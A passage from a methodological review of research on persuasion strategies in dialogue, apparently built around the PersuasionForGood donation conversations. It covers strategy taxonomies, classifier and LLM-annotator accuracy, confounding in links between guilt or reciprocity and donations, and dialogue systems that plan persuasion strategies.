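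Long lists are useful when a broad category combines strategies with different effects. A study that uses Wang and colleagues' broad "emotion appeal" label cannot show whether guilt discourages donors. Petrova and colleagues label guilt separately and found it associated with fewer donations, even though none of their 11 broad categories was significant after correction. In the Bath ratings, humour and anger are both "appeals to emotion", but humour scores 2.22 for harm and anger scores 5.03.

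Researchers often shorten long lists. *Persuasion strategies for litigators and negotiators*, for example, uses only seven of Kellermann's strategies to compare how people argue in litigation and negotiation. A shorter list makes the work manageable, but it leaves out any strategy the researchers did not expect to matter.

With a nested list, researchers can label finely and then add the labels up into broader categories, whereas they cannot split a broad label without rereading the conversations. But the totals depend on which labels are grouped together. Petrova and colleagues place guilt under norms, morality and values, where it accounts for 10% of the turns. Muir and colleagues place it under appeals to emotion. If Petrova and colleagues had done the same, guilt would make up 17% of their emotional category, and that category would look worse for donations. Researchers should therefore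 decide how to group the labels before they look at who donated.

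## How well can a program recognise a strategy?

Labelling thousands of sentences by hand is slow, so researchers who have settled on a list of strategies usually want a program to apply it. The program can be used for recognition, which means naming the strategy in a sentence that someone has already written, or for prediction, which means naming the strategy that the persuader will use next, given the conversation so far. Prediction is harder to score because several strategies may be sensible at the same point. If a persuadee says "I'm not sure", for example, the persuader could cite the charity's record or ask what the worry is.

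Ma and colleagues test whether a program can predict a persuader's next technique. Their program infers what the persuadee wants and believes, then picks one of nine techniques for the next turn. With added knowledge from earlier conversations, the small open model Qwen3-8B beat OpenAI's GPT-5 by 17% at this choice. A choice counts as correct if it matches the label on what the persuader did next, so the score measures how well a program imitates those persuaders rather than whether it could persuade anyone. Prediction depends on recognition, since a program can't learn which strategy tends to come next until someone has labelled the conversations.

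### The 2019 classifier

Wang and colleagues built a program that gives each of the persuader's sentences one of 11 labels: the ten strategies, or "non-strategy" for everything else. They knew that a sentence can use several strategies at once, but to keep the model simple they had it choose only the most prominent. The program, a hybrid recurrent-convolutional network, uses five kinds of information:

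- The sentence itself. The program represents each word as 300 numbers that reflect how people use it. A recurrent network, which processes words in order, reads the sentence in both directions to take account of the surrounding words. A pooling step then keeps the highest value of each feature, so a telling phrase counts wherever it appears.
- The persuadee's previous utterance. A second recurrent network reads it first, and the program starts on the persuader's sentence from the state in which that network finished.
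- The turn's position in the conversation, since some strategies tend to come early and others late.
- Sentiment, as three scores for negative, neutral and positive wording. Emotion appeals average 0.22 for negative wording and 0.10 for positive, because persuaders often describe sad facts.
- Patterns of letters, from a network that had already learned from 80 million Amazon reviews.

The researchers split the labelled sentences into five parts and tested the program on each part after training it on the other four. With all five kinds of information, the program gave 74.8% of sentences the same label as the human coders. Its macro F1, a score that gives rare strategies as much weight as common ones, was 59.6%. With the sentence alone, it reached 74.3% and 59.0%, so the other four kinds of information together added only about 22 matches among the 4,313 sentences. Adding only sentiment gave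 a macro F1 of 59.7%, slightly higher than adding all four, so differences this small are probably noise.

Wang and colleagues tried four ways of encoding the persuadee's previous utterance. Three lowered both scores, and the other raised accuracy by 0.1 points. They attribute this to the utterances being long and complex, which makes them hard to encode. Another likely reason is that most sentences can be labelled without context. For example, "Have you heard of Save the Children?" is a source-related inquiry whatever came before it.

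Some sentences, however, can't be labelled without their context. *Persuasive Dialogue Understanding* (Chen, Ghosal and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a conversation in which the persuadee asks whether the persuader gives to the charity, and the persuader replies only "I do." The coders labelled this reply self-modeling because of the question before it.

Such cases seem to be uncommon. Saha, Kalra and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of BERT on Persuasion for Good*, measured how much knowing the type of the persuadee's last utterance reduces uncertainty about the persuader's next strategy. They put this mutual information at 0.145, only 5% to 8% of the total uncertainty about the label, depending on the unit they used. Knowing the persuader's own previous strategy reduces the uncertainty even less. Chen and colleagues also added a component that learns which labels tend to follow which,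 but it did not improve their results. They suggest that persuasion has no strict grammar. This is also discouraging for predicting the next strategy, at least for programs that see only the sequence of labels.

### Accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy, the share of sentences that a program labels correctly, can be misleading when one label is much more common than the rest. A program that labelled every sentence "non-strategy" would recognise no strategies but still be right on 1,737 of the 4,313 sentences, an accuracy of 40.3%.

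F1 combines two measures for each label. Precision is the share of the program's uses of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of the sentences with that label that the program finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels. The program that always answers "non-strategy" has a precision of 40.3% and a recall of 100% on that label, which gives an F1 of 57.4%. It scores zero on each of the ten strategies, so its macro F1 is 57.4% divided by 11, or 5.2%.

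Wang and colleagues report a "majority vote" baseline with an accuracy of 18.1% and a macro F1 of 5.21%, but no program that always gives the same answer could produce both numbers. Always answering "credibility appeal", the most common strategy, would give an accuracy of 18.1% but a macro F1 of only 2.8%. The table apparently combines the accuracy of that baseline with the macro F1 of a different one. The correct accuracy is 40.3%, so the classifier beats the baseline by about 35 points, which is still a large improvement, rather than the 57 points the table implies.

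### Better models and familiar mistakes

Later researchers replaced the 2019 network with models already trained on large amounts of text. Chen and colleagues used one of these, RoBERTa, and got a macro F1 of 63.3% from single sentences and at best 65.5% with context.

Saha and colleagues used BERT, a similar model with 110 million weights. Training it on the labelled sentences alone gave a macro F1 of 60.6%, barely better than the 2019 program. Showing it rare labels more often during training raised the score to 68.1%. They then also trained it on two easier questions: whether a sentence is persuasive at all, and whether it is an appeal, an inquiry or neither. The model answers these by adding up the probabilities it has given to the individual strategies, so confusing two appeals is penalised less than confusing an appeal with a greeting. This brought macro F1 to 70.4% and accuracy to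 79.5%. Context also helped BERT more than it helped the 2019 program, adding 1.7 points of macro F1, so weak encoding was probably part of the earlier problem.

The table shows the F1 of their best version for each label, along with the number of labelled sentences.

| Label | Sentences | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source-related inquiry | 167 | 90.7% |
| Non-strategy | 1,737 | 88.3% |
| Credibility appeal | 779 | 85.2% |
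| Donation information | 362 | 77.7% |
| Emotion appeal | 237 | 73.9% |
| Personal-related inquiry | 151 | 70.5% |
| Self-modeling | 150 | 70.0% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 134 | 67.4% |
| Logical appeal | 325 | 58.9% |
| Task-related inquiry | 180 | 51.6% |
| Personal story | 91 | 41.0% |

A shortage of examples explains only part of this. The program is far worse at recognising logical appeals than source-related inquiries, even though there are about twice as many logical appeals. People ask whether someone has heard of the charity in much the same words each time, but they can argue for a donation in many different ways.

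Many of the mistakes are understandable. The 2019 program sometimes labelled personal stories as emotion appeals, because stories often contain emotional words, while Chen and colleagues' program tended to label them as non-strategy. The 2019 program also confused foot-in-the-door with logical appeal. "Even five cents can help save children's life" encourages a small gift and gives a reason for it, so either label is reasonable. The coders labelled "I donate money to save the children" as a personal story, and the best version of Saha and colleagues' program labelled it as self-modeling.

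Some of the human labels are also questionable. In the conversation that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the coders chose logical appeal for a sentence in which the speaker calls Save the Children "a great charity" and praises its work around the world. The sentence contains no argument, so credibility appeal would fit better, but a program that chose it would be marked wrong.

Disagreement between coders limits how high a program can meaningfully score. Two coders with an alpha of 0.70, the minimum that Wang and colleagues required, would give the same label to about 77% of sentences. The best BERT version matched the coders' labels on 79.5%. This suggests that much of the remaining error comes from ambiguous sentences and inconsistent labels. It doesn't show that the program is a better judge than a person, because the coders may have agreed more than the minimum, and the program could learn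 their habits from the training examples.

*Generative Framework for Personalized Persuasion* (2025) reports a puzzling accuracy of 92.3% on the same 300 conversations. It used two versions of GPT-2, an old and fairly small language model, with 27 labels for persuaders and 23 for persuadees. Saha and colleagues reached only 61.8% with 23 persuadee labels. The 30-point difference is too large to credit to GPT-2, so the test was probably easier in some way.

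Even the usual test may be slightly too easy. The training set has 3,450 sentences and the test set has 863, almost exactly a four-to-one split, which suggests that Wang and colleagues divided the data by sentence and not by conversation. If so, a program could be trained on some of a persuader's sentences and tested on others from the same conversation.

### Learning from outcomes

Hand labels are expensive, but records often show whether a request succeeded. In *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasion Strategies*, Chen and Yang (2021) tried to use these outcomes to help a program learn to recognise strategies. They collected about 108,000 written requests from Kiva, where people make interest-free loans to small businesses, and from two Reddit forums where people ask strangers for a loan or a free pizza. Research assistants labelled each sentence in a small share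 of the requests, using eight strategies such as politeness, scarcity and evidence.

The program learns in four ways at once:

1. It reads a sentence and produces two things, a guess at the strategy and a summary of the remaining content.
2. It tries to rebuild the sentence from the guess and the summary. It can learn from its errors here even if nobody has labelled the sentence.
3. It combines the guesses and summaries for a whole request to predict the outcome, such as whether the writer got a pizza.
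4. If a person has labelled the sentence, it also compares its guess with that label.

In symbols, with s for the sentence, y for the strategy and z for the content, the model assumes:

p(s, z, y) = p(s | z, y) × p(z) × p(y)

The last two terms treat strategy and content as independent, but a writer probably can't express every kind of content with every strategy. In one of Chen and Yang's examples of scarcity, "I haven't ate a meal in two days", the urgency is hard to separate from the content.

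The next table compares the macro F1 scores of their best version, which includes BERT, with those of BERT trained on the labelled sentences alone. Twenty labelled requests contain 59 to 99 sentences, depending on the website.

| Source | BERT, 20 labelled requests | Chen and Yang, 20 | BERT, all labelled requests | Chen and Yang, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiva | 28.6% | 34.2% | 57.0% | 59.1% |
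| Pizza forum | 30.6% | 41.0% | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| Loan forum | 56.7% | 62.6% | 74.6% | 75.9% |

The method helps most when labels are scarce, but predicting outcomes seems to contribute little of the improvement. Chen and Yang also tested simpler versions without BERT, one that only rebuilt sentences and one that predicted outcomes as well. Predicting outcomes added between 0.3 and 0.6 points with 20 labelled requests, and made the Kiva score slightly worse with all the labels.

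Outcomes are probably a poor training signal because they are hard to predict from the text. On the pizza forum, the best version was right 67.8% of the time about whether a request would succeed. About 70% of requests failed, so always predicting failure would have done about as well. Even with every label, the Kiva and pizza scores stayed below 60%, and adding more labels improved the results far more than adding outcomes did.

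### Language models as annotators

A large language model can label sentences without any training examples, from written definitions in a prompt. This is how Petrova and colleagues applied their 41 strategies and nine other labels. Their three models first chose a broad category for each turn and then a label within it. The researchers measured how often the models agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

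Kappa has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, but it compares two annotators and estimates chance agreement from how often each of them uses each label.

The simplest question was whether a turn contains any persuasion strategy, and pairs of models agreed on the answer for 84% to 88% of turns. The main model, Qwen3, found no strategy in 44% of turns. If two models each answered "no strategy" at random 44% of the time, they would agree on 51% of turns (0.44² + 0.56²). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.84 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51), or about 0.67, for 84% agreement. The reported range is 0.66 to 0.75.

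On the full list of 41 labels, kappa fell to between 0.38 and 0.54. Two models would rarely match by chance with so many labels, so a pair chose the same one on roughly 42% to 57% of turns. All three models matched on 34.1%. Chen and Yang's human annotators reached average kappas between 0.54 and 0.62, but with only eight strategies. No one has measured how well people agree on the full list, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from model error.

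Models can be much less reliable on rare labels than the overall figures suggest. Qwen3 found guilt in 104 conversations, Mistral Small 3.2 in 35 and Phi-4 in 36, but all three found it in only 16.

Petrova and colleagues also compared Qwen3's labels with the 2019 human labels, after merging each set into three classes (appeals, inquiries and everything else). Kappa was 0.51 and macro F1 was 70%. Saha and colleagues' BERT reached 90% on the same three classes. BERT had an advantage because it had trained on the human labels and used the original definitions, whereas Qwen3 labelled whole turns under a different scheme. Even so, a researcher who already has a few thousand labelled sentences may get better results by training a small model than by prompting a larger one.

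### Checking a label is easier than choosing one

An expert reviewed 100 of the labelled turns and accepted 84 of the labels. This is much higher than the agreement between the models, but the expert had an easier task. Someone who labels a turn blind has to find the best of 50 options, while a reviewer only has to decide whether the label shown is acceptable. If a program called "That's fine any amount helps" a logical appeal, a reviewer might accept the label because the sentence gives a reason of sorts, but might have chosen foot-in-the-door if no label had been shown. The same reviewer could accept several different labels for one turn, so 84% approval is possible even if the models often disagree. Petrova and colleagues recognise this difference and recommend a blind test with several annotators.

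Seeing a label can also change a person's judgement. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers shifted towards a language model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task, though experts might resist more. The same problem may affect Ma and colleagues' data, because a language model labelled the conversations and people then corrected the labels. Their annotators had to pass a test, which eight of 23 candidates failed, but a qualified annotator can still leave a doubtful label in place. Any model tested on that data could therefore score higher for labelling conversations the way the first model did.

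One remedy is to have people choose first and show them the model's answer afterwards. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this in a study of what a text reveals about its writer. Among the disputed items, the annotators' labels were nearly always right, but they had missed about half the cases in many categories. The model identified some of these, such as a complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian. Models may be useful for finding what annotators overlook, though they shouldn't decide the final labels.

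### Do stronger models agree with people?

Petrova and colleagues used fairly small models, and some other discouraging results come from small or older ones. For example, Piskorski and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on sentences in Slavic languages without giving the models any examples, and the macro F1 scores were between 0.20 and 0.29.

Newer models can do much better. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), two members of the research team labelled persuasion strategies in 100 items and agreed at a kappa of 0.66. GPT-5.1 agreed with one of them at 0.57 and with the other at 0.74, so it agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. A second model, GLM-5.2, relabelled the whole collection and agreed with GPT-5.1 at 0.82, which is higher than any of the agreement scores involving a person. The models may have agreed more because they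 learned from similar text, so their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), by contrast, the models generally agreed less than the human annotators did, especially on the more subjective categories. The researchers counted a strategy as present only if all three models found it, which reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. The same rule applied to Petrova and colleagues' labels would cut the number of conversations Qwen3 labelled as containing guilt from 104 to 16.

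A more capable model may also disagree with weaker ones. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) had five models score arguments on six strategies, and OpenAI's o3 agreed least with the others. Without human scores, nobody can tell whether o3 understood the strategies better or applied them strangely.

Researchers therefore need human labels even if a model does most of the labelling. Before labelling 6,000 conversations, *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) compared three models, each with two kinds of prompt and three randomness settings, against two experts' labels for 53 AI replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, but with 18 combinations and only 53 replies, that may partly have been luck. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.85 with all decisions pooled, but 0.60 with each technique weighted equally, so the rarer techniques were probably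 harder even for experts.

How much these errors matter depends on what the labels are for. Petrova and colleagues warn that noisy labels may make real links between strategies and donations look weaker. Random errors do have this effect, but a model's errors may not be random, because their models also received the persuadee's recent replies as input. If a model is more likely to label a remark a guilt trip when the persuadee already sounds reluctant, its errors could make guilt look more harmful than it is.

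## Do the labels explain who is persuaded?

Wang and colleagues tested whether each of their ten strategies was linked to giving. They used the 300 hand-labelled conversations but kept only the first one for anyone who had taken part more than once, which left 252 persuadees. Only donation information had a statistically significant link.

A logistic regression estimated how each factor was related to the odds of donating, which are the chance of donating divided by the chance of not donating. Donation information had a coefficient of 0.31. If the factor is the number of such sentences, each extra one went with 36% higher odds (e^0.31 ≈ 1.36), which is the difference between a 50% chance of donating and about 58%. Personal stories had a slightly larger coefficient, 0.36, but persuaders told so few that the estimate is very imprecise. Emotion appeals (0.03), logical appeals (0.06) and self-modeling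 (−0.02) had almost no link to donating.

One significant result out of ten is weak evidence. Even if none of the strategies had any effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). Wang and colleagues did not correct for running multiple tests.

They also point out that people who already want to give may ask how to do it, so wanting to give may lead to the donation information rather than result from it. In such cases the label is a sign that persuasion has already worked. In the conversation they print, the persuadee says "That sounds great" and asks whether the money comes out of the reward, and the persuader's answer counts as donation information.

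### All 1,017 conversations

Petrova and colleagues could study more than three times as many conversations because language models did the labelling. But they did not really retest the 2019 result, since none of their 41 strategies matches donation information. The nearest label is probably "logistics / coordination", which they treat as conversation management.

None of their 11 broad categories had a significant link to donating after correction for multiple tests. Together, the categories had a pseudo R² of 0.015, on this measure:

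pseudo R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model ÷ log-likelihood with no predictors)

The log-likelihood is higher when a model gives more probability to what people did. A model with no predictors gives every persuadee the same 54% chance of donating. Pseudo R² is 0 if adding the categories doesn't improve on that model's log-likelihood, and 1 if they predict every decision perfectly.

A value of 0.015 is tiny. The model with no predictors assigns a geometric mean probability of 50.1% to what the persuadees did, and adding the categories raises this to 50.7%. Some of that gain is probably due to chance, since 11 irrelevant predictors would produce a value of about 0.008 on average in a dataset of this size.

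The researchers then added the persuadee's sentiment and interest, which a model had rated in every reply. Pseudo R² rose to 0.082, or an average probability of about 53%. So the persuadee's replies are more informative about who gives than the persuader's strategies are, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

The strategies may matter more than these figures show, because the analysis records only whether a strategy appeared. It counts a moving story the same as a dull one and ignores the order of the four or five strategies in a typical conversation.

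### Guilt and reciprocity

Two of the narrower labels did have sizeable links to giving. Persuadees donated in 32.7% of the conversations in which the main model, Qwen3, found guilt induction, and in 56.0% of the others. For reciprocity, which includes offers to match a gift, the figures were 72.2% and 52.2%.

Petrova and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 22 strategies, a p-value has to be below about 0.0023 instead of 0.05. The p-value for guilt is well below that threshold. The paper's text and table conflict on whether another strategy, commitment and consistency, also meets it.

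The reciprocity result is less certain than the guilt result. The gap is 20 points with Qwen3's labels, 10 with Phi-4's and 6 with Mistral's, and the gap with Mistral's labels is not significant. The 2019 scheme put "I will match your donation" under self-modeling, which had no link to giving. Persuaders may also offer to match a gift because the other person has just agreed to make one. One turn labelled reciprocity began with "That's great!", so the persuadee had presumably already said something encouraging.

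Guilt may have the opposite problem. A persuader whose listener agrees at once has no reason to try a guilt trip, so guilt may be a response to reluctance. This reverse causation could produce a large gap even if guilt had no effect at all. Imagine 1,000 persuadees, of whom 500 are willing and donate 80% of the time, and 500 are reluctant and donate 20% of the time. Persuaders try guilt on 20 of the willing and 80 of the reluctant:

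| | Willing | Reluctant | Donations | Donation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 20 | 80 | 16 + 16 = 32 | 32% |
| No guilt | 480 | 420 | 384 + 84 = 468 | 52% |

Guilt changes nobody's decision here, yet it appears to cost 20 percentage points.

The timing of guilt in the real conversations fits this explanation. When the first guilt trip came early, 45.9% of persuadees donated, compared with 34.3% when it came in the middle and 15.6% when it came late, by which time most willing people would have agreed. Only the late group differed significantly from conversations without guilt, where 56.0% donated. The early group contained just 37 conversations, so its rate is uncertain by about 16 points either way.

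### Adjusting for reluctance

Petrova and colleagues also tried to take the persuadee's attitude into account. The unadjusted comparison, as an odds ratio, is:

- Odds of donating with guilt: 34 donors ÷ 70 non-donors = 0.486
- Odds without guilt: 511 donors ÷ 402 non-donors = 1.271
- Odds ratio: 0.486 ÷ 1.271 = 0.38

After adjustment for sentiment and interest, the odds ratio is about 0.60. That would lower a 56% chance of donating to about 43%, a drop of 13 points instead of 23.

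The adjustment in effect compares persuadees who sounded equally positive and interested. If a persuadee's reluctance prompted the guilt trip, this removes some of the bias, but it can't remove all of it, because a persuadee may sound friendly and still have no intention of giving.

The adjustment can also remove part of a real effect. Suppose a guilt trip annoys someone, who then replies coldly and gives nothing. The cold reply is part of the guilt trip's effect, but the adjustment treats it as a difference between persuadees unrelated to the guilt trip. The true odds ratio could therefore be above or below 0.60. Using only the replies before the first guilt trip would avoid removing part of the effect, but would still miss any reluctance the persuadee had not shown.

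### Three models, one set of donations

The guilt gap was between 23 and 24 points with each of the three models' labels, even though the models largely disagreed about which conversations contained guilt. Six of the 16 persuadees (37.5%) donated in conversations that all three models labelled as containing guilt, and 19 of 63 (30.2%) donated in those that only Qwen3 labelled that way.

This makes it unlikely that the result comes from a quirk in how one model labels guilt. But all three models labelled the same conversations, with the same donations, so their agreement is not evidence that the gap would appear among new people. If persuaders turn to guilt when they meet resistance, every model that recognises guilt will find the same gap. A model that tends to apply the guilt label wherever the persuadee sounds reluctant will also find it.

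### How persuadees resist

If reluctance explains so much, it makes sense to label what the persuadee says as well. In *RESPER*, Dutt, Sinha and colleagues (2021) used psychological research to define seven resisting strategies. They labelled 530 conversations from PersuasionForGood and 800 simulated negotiations between buyers and sellers on Craigslist, a classified ads website.

The table lists the strategies for the donation task. A positive coefficient means the strategy was associated with refusing to donate, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

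| Strategy | Example | Share of persuadee utterances | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source derogation | "My money probably won't go to the right place" | 2.2% | 0.04 |
| Counter-argument | "There are other people who are richer" | 2.3% | −0.01 |
| Personal choice | "I prefer to volunteer my time" | 2.5% | 0.15 |
| Information inquiry | "What percentage of the money goes to the children?" | 7.2% | 0.18* |
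| Self-pity | "I have my own children" | 1.6% | 0.10 |
| Hesitance | "I might have to wait until my check arrives" | 1.8% | 0.34 |
| Self-assertion | "Not today" | 0.9% | 0.84* |

The remaining 82% of utterances contained no resistance, and some of the 18% labelled as resistance may not have either. Dutt and colleagues count "i would like to know more about it" as an information inquiry, and therefore as resistance, but it could equally be a sign of interest. They argue that people ask such questions partly to check that the charity is genuine and partly to find grounds for refusing.

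They also built a program to recognise the strategies, using BERT to read each utterance and a second network to carry information forward from earlier in the conversation. The program's macro F1 was 0.56 on the donation conversations and 0.66 on the negotiations. Without the earlier utterances, the donation score fell to 0.52. The program's most common mistake was to miss resistance altogether.

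Dutt and colleagues had another program predict who would donate, given only the sequence of strategy labels. Its macro F1 was 0.59 with the persuader's strategies, 0.62 with the persuadee's resisting strategies and 0.65 with both. Random guessing would score about 0.50.

The resistance labels predicted the outcome slightly better than the persuasion labels did, by 0.03. Hand-made labels for the persuaders exist for only 300 conversations, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. The persuadee's labels also have an unfair advantage. Self-assertion, the strongest predictor, means refusing without giving a reason, so this label often gives away the decision being predicted. A fairer test would use only the part of each conversation before the persuadee answers the request.

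In the negotiations too, the outcome was easier to predict from the strategies of the person under pressure to pay. The buyer's strategies predicted whether the seller would get a good price much better (0.62) than the seller's own did (0.46), and adding the seller's strategies to the buyer's slightly lowered the score.

### Changed minds on Reddit

Two studies from 2026 look at Change My View, a Reddit forum where users award a delta to a comment that changes their mind. Both use language models to label or score persuasion strategies.

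Freeborn and colleagues cut discussions off at a random point and asked a language model how likely the original poster was to award a delta. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a delta, 0 for none). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.31, which is worse than always answering 50%. After the researchers adjusted its forecasts, it scored 0.24, which is only slightly better.

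The researchers then added their ten strategy labels and say this markedly improved prediction. But they give no Brier scores for the models that used the labels, so it is unclear how large the improvement was or whether the forecasts became good enough to be useful.

Conceding a point (coefficient +0.86) and building empathy (+0.39) were associated with more deltas, while challenging the poster's arguments (−0.37) and changing the subject (−0.48) were associated with fewer. Logical reasoning had a small negative coefficient (−0.16, p = 0.029), but it would not be significant after correcting for ten tests, which would require a p-value below 0.005.

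A reply is more likely to include a concession when the two sides already agree on a good deal, or when the poster has started to give way. Stubborn posters may also attract more direct challenges. The pattern therefore doesn't show that people should concede more and argue less. It resembles the results for guilt and reciprocity in the donation conversations, where friendly moves went with success and confrontational ones with failure.

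*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* partly addresses this problem by comparing two replies to the same post, one of which won a delta. The poster's stubbornness therefore can't explain why only one succeeded. But the replies have different writers, and a writer who justifies their claims well may also know more about the subject.

The task was to pick the winner in 807 pairs of replies. A language model analysed each reply six times, looking for a different strategy each time, such as justification, distraction or an attack on someone's reputation. After each analysis, it rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 10. The researchers either averaged the six ratings or trained a small network to combine them. The table shows how often each method picked the winner.

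| Model | One rating, reply only | One rating, with original post | Average of six | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 59.5% | 60.7% | 61.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.8% | 59.5% | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% | 62.0% | 60.7% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.1% | 60.8% | 61.8% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 55.5% | 59.0% | 60.6% | 64.5% |

Much of the improvement over the first column comes from giving the model the original post. After that, averaging six strategy-based ratings adds about one point, which is less than the uncertainty in any single figure. The trained network does better, but it learned from 2,746 pairs with known winners, while the single ratings used none.

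A control provides better evidence for the strategies. Four of the models also analysed each reply six times with general instructions that mentioned no strategies. They picked the winner 57.5% to 60.6% of the time, compared with 60.7% to 62.8% when they looked for strategies, so the strategies seem to help a little.

We can't use these ratings to determine which strategies work, because the models rated how persuasive each reply was rather than how much it used each strategy. All five models gave winning replies higher average ratings on all six strategies, including distraction and manipulative wording. This would be odd if the ratings measured the strategies separately, which suggests that all six reflect the reply's general quality.

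The same method failed on PersuasionForGood, where the researchers used the persuader's turns to predict the amount donated. Its typical error was $4.63, while predicting the average donation for everyone would have given an error of about $4.24. The method did far better than asking models to guess the amount directly, which gave errors above $100, but those guesses were wild and the data include entries as high as $700.

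### What random assignment adds

Persuaders in all of these conversations chose their own strategies, usually in response to what the other person had said. More conversations would give more precise estimates of the link between strategies and persuasion, but they wouldn't show whether the strategy or the persuadee's inclination came first.

Random assignment breaks that link. Suppose a coin toss, rather than the persuader, decided who heard a guilt trip in the imaginary example. The guilt group would then contain roughly equal numbers of willing and reluctant people, and about 50% would donate whether or not they heard the guilt trip. If the difference in donations between the groups were larger than chance could explain, it would be due to the guilt trip. Random assignment also tends to balance characteristics that nobody measured, which adjustment cannot do.

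Guilt looks more effective in studies designed to test it than in the donation conversations. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 26 such studies, with 7,512 participants, and found a small positive effect of 0.19 standard deviations. That average covers several outcomes, including attitudes and feelings of guilt as well as behaviour, so it doesn't refute the negative link in PersuasionForGood. The paper also describes experiments suggesting that an explicit demand, such as a request for a donation, can make guilty people feel coerced. Guilt may therefore help in an advertisement but backfire when someone asks for money in a conversation.

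Shi and colleagues added random assignment to the Save the Children task. Their chatbot talked to 790 people, each randomly assigned to be asked personal questions, non-personal questions, both or neither. Talkative or generous people were therefore no more likely than others to get the personal questions.

Their main finding was that people who thought the chatbot was human were more likely to donate. The researchers randomly assigned the name on the screen, either "Jessie" or "Jessie [bot]", but they couldn't assign what people believed. Trusting people may be more likely both to take a chatbot for a human and to give to charity, which could explain the finding. The chatbot also explained the donation procedure whenever someone asked about it, so how much donation information people received still depended partly on their interest.

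Experiments also need many participants. If about half of people donate anyway, researchers need roughly 390 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference. Shi and colleagues had about 200 for each type of question, enough to detect a difference of about 14 points. Testing all 41 of Petrova and colleagues' strategies against a common comparison group would take more than 16,000 people, and correcting for multiple tests would raise that number.

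## How are dialogue systems taught to choose a strategy?

At each turn, a persuasive dialogue system has to choose a strategy and then write a reply that carries it out. Suppose someone asked to donate replies, "I might have to wait until my check arrives." The system could choose foot-in-the-door and write, "Even ten cents would help." Or it could choose donation information and explain that the gift comes out of the payment for the task, so there is no need to wait. The explanation is the better reply if the check is the real obstacle, but both replies may fail if the person is politely refusing.

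The obvious way to teach a system to choose a strategy is to have it imitate human persuaders. In *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) tried this with several models on PersuasionForGood, and none predicted the persuader's next move correctly more than 25% of the time. Predictions of only whether the persuader would propose a donation were correct 74% of the time. Even perfect imitation might not help, because nobody knows whether the persuaders' choices were good.

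### Writing a reply to order

Writing the reply has proved easier than choosing the strategy. A language model that has only learned to continue conversations may not follow the intended strategy. The chatbot RAP, described in *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (2022), therefore gives the model a label such as "emotional appeal" along with the conversation. Experts set the order of strategies in advance, so RAP doesn't learn which label to use. With larger models, developers can put the instruction in the prompt. *Controllable Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Generation through Prompting* (2023) writes each strategy into the conversation history in ordinary words.

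Models follow such instructions well. In *Persuading across Diverse Domains*, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT check 600 replies that GPT-4 had written to fit particular strategies, and it judged 99.1% of them consistent with those strategies. The true figure may be lower, because the model that did the checking came from the same company. A reply that fits its strategy may also fail to persuade.

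### Looking ahead

A dialogue system can choose a strategy by simulating how the conversation might continue. Sanders and colleagues built such a system in 2022. They trained RoBERTa on 577 PersuasionForGood conversations to estimate how well a conversation was going. The score the model learned to predict combined the donation with other measures, such as sentiment and personality, each weighted by how closely it was related to donations.

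The system drafts three replies and simulates three continuations of each, every one five utterances long. It sends the reply whose continuations score best on average. It never names a strategy, so it chooses any strategy only indirectly, by choosing a reply.

Sanders and colleagues tested the system by giving it the first ten utterances of each of 133 real conversations and having it write the next ten, playing both people. The simulated persuadee pledged a donation in 38% of conversations when the system did not look ahead and in 47% when it did. This test was unusually favourable, because the same conversation model, DialoGPT, wrote both the continuations the system used to look ahead and the persuadee's replies. The researchers acknowledge that people may not respond as DialoGPT does.

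Yu and colleagues' system, GDP-Zero, needs no training and searches over named strategies. It prompts ChatGPT to do all the work:

1. The program picks a strategy to explore. ChatGPT writes the persuader's line and then answers as the persuadee.
2. When the search reaches a new point, ChatGPT suggests which strategies might come next.
3. The program adds the question "Would you like to make a donation?" and has ChatGPT answer several times as the persuadee. The answers give an estimate of how likely a donation is.
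4. The program updates the average estimate for every strategy on the path, and starts again.

To decide what to explore, it gives each strategy a score:

score = average estimate + c × √(total tries) ÷ (1 + tries of this strategy)

The constant c controls how much the program favours strategies it has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1 and the persuadee is waiting for the check. The program has tried foot-in-the-door seven times, with an average of 0.6, and donation information twice, with an average of 0.5. Their scores are 0.6 + 3/8 ≈ 0.98 and 0.5 + 3/3 = 1.5, so it tries donation information next. When the search ends, it uses the strategy it has tried most often. During the search, it also rewrites the simulated lines on different passes, so that one odd reply doesn't distort the whole search.

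With ChatGPT as the judge, GDP-Zero's replies beat ordinary ChatGPT replies 59.3% of the time after 50 simulations, but only 50.9% after ten. Running 50 simulations took 740 seconds instead of 36, which is too slow for a live conversation.

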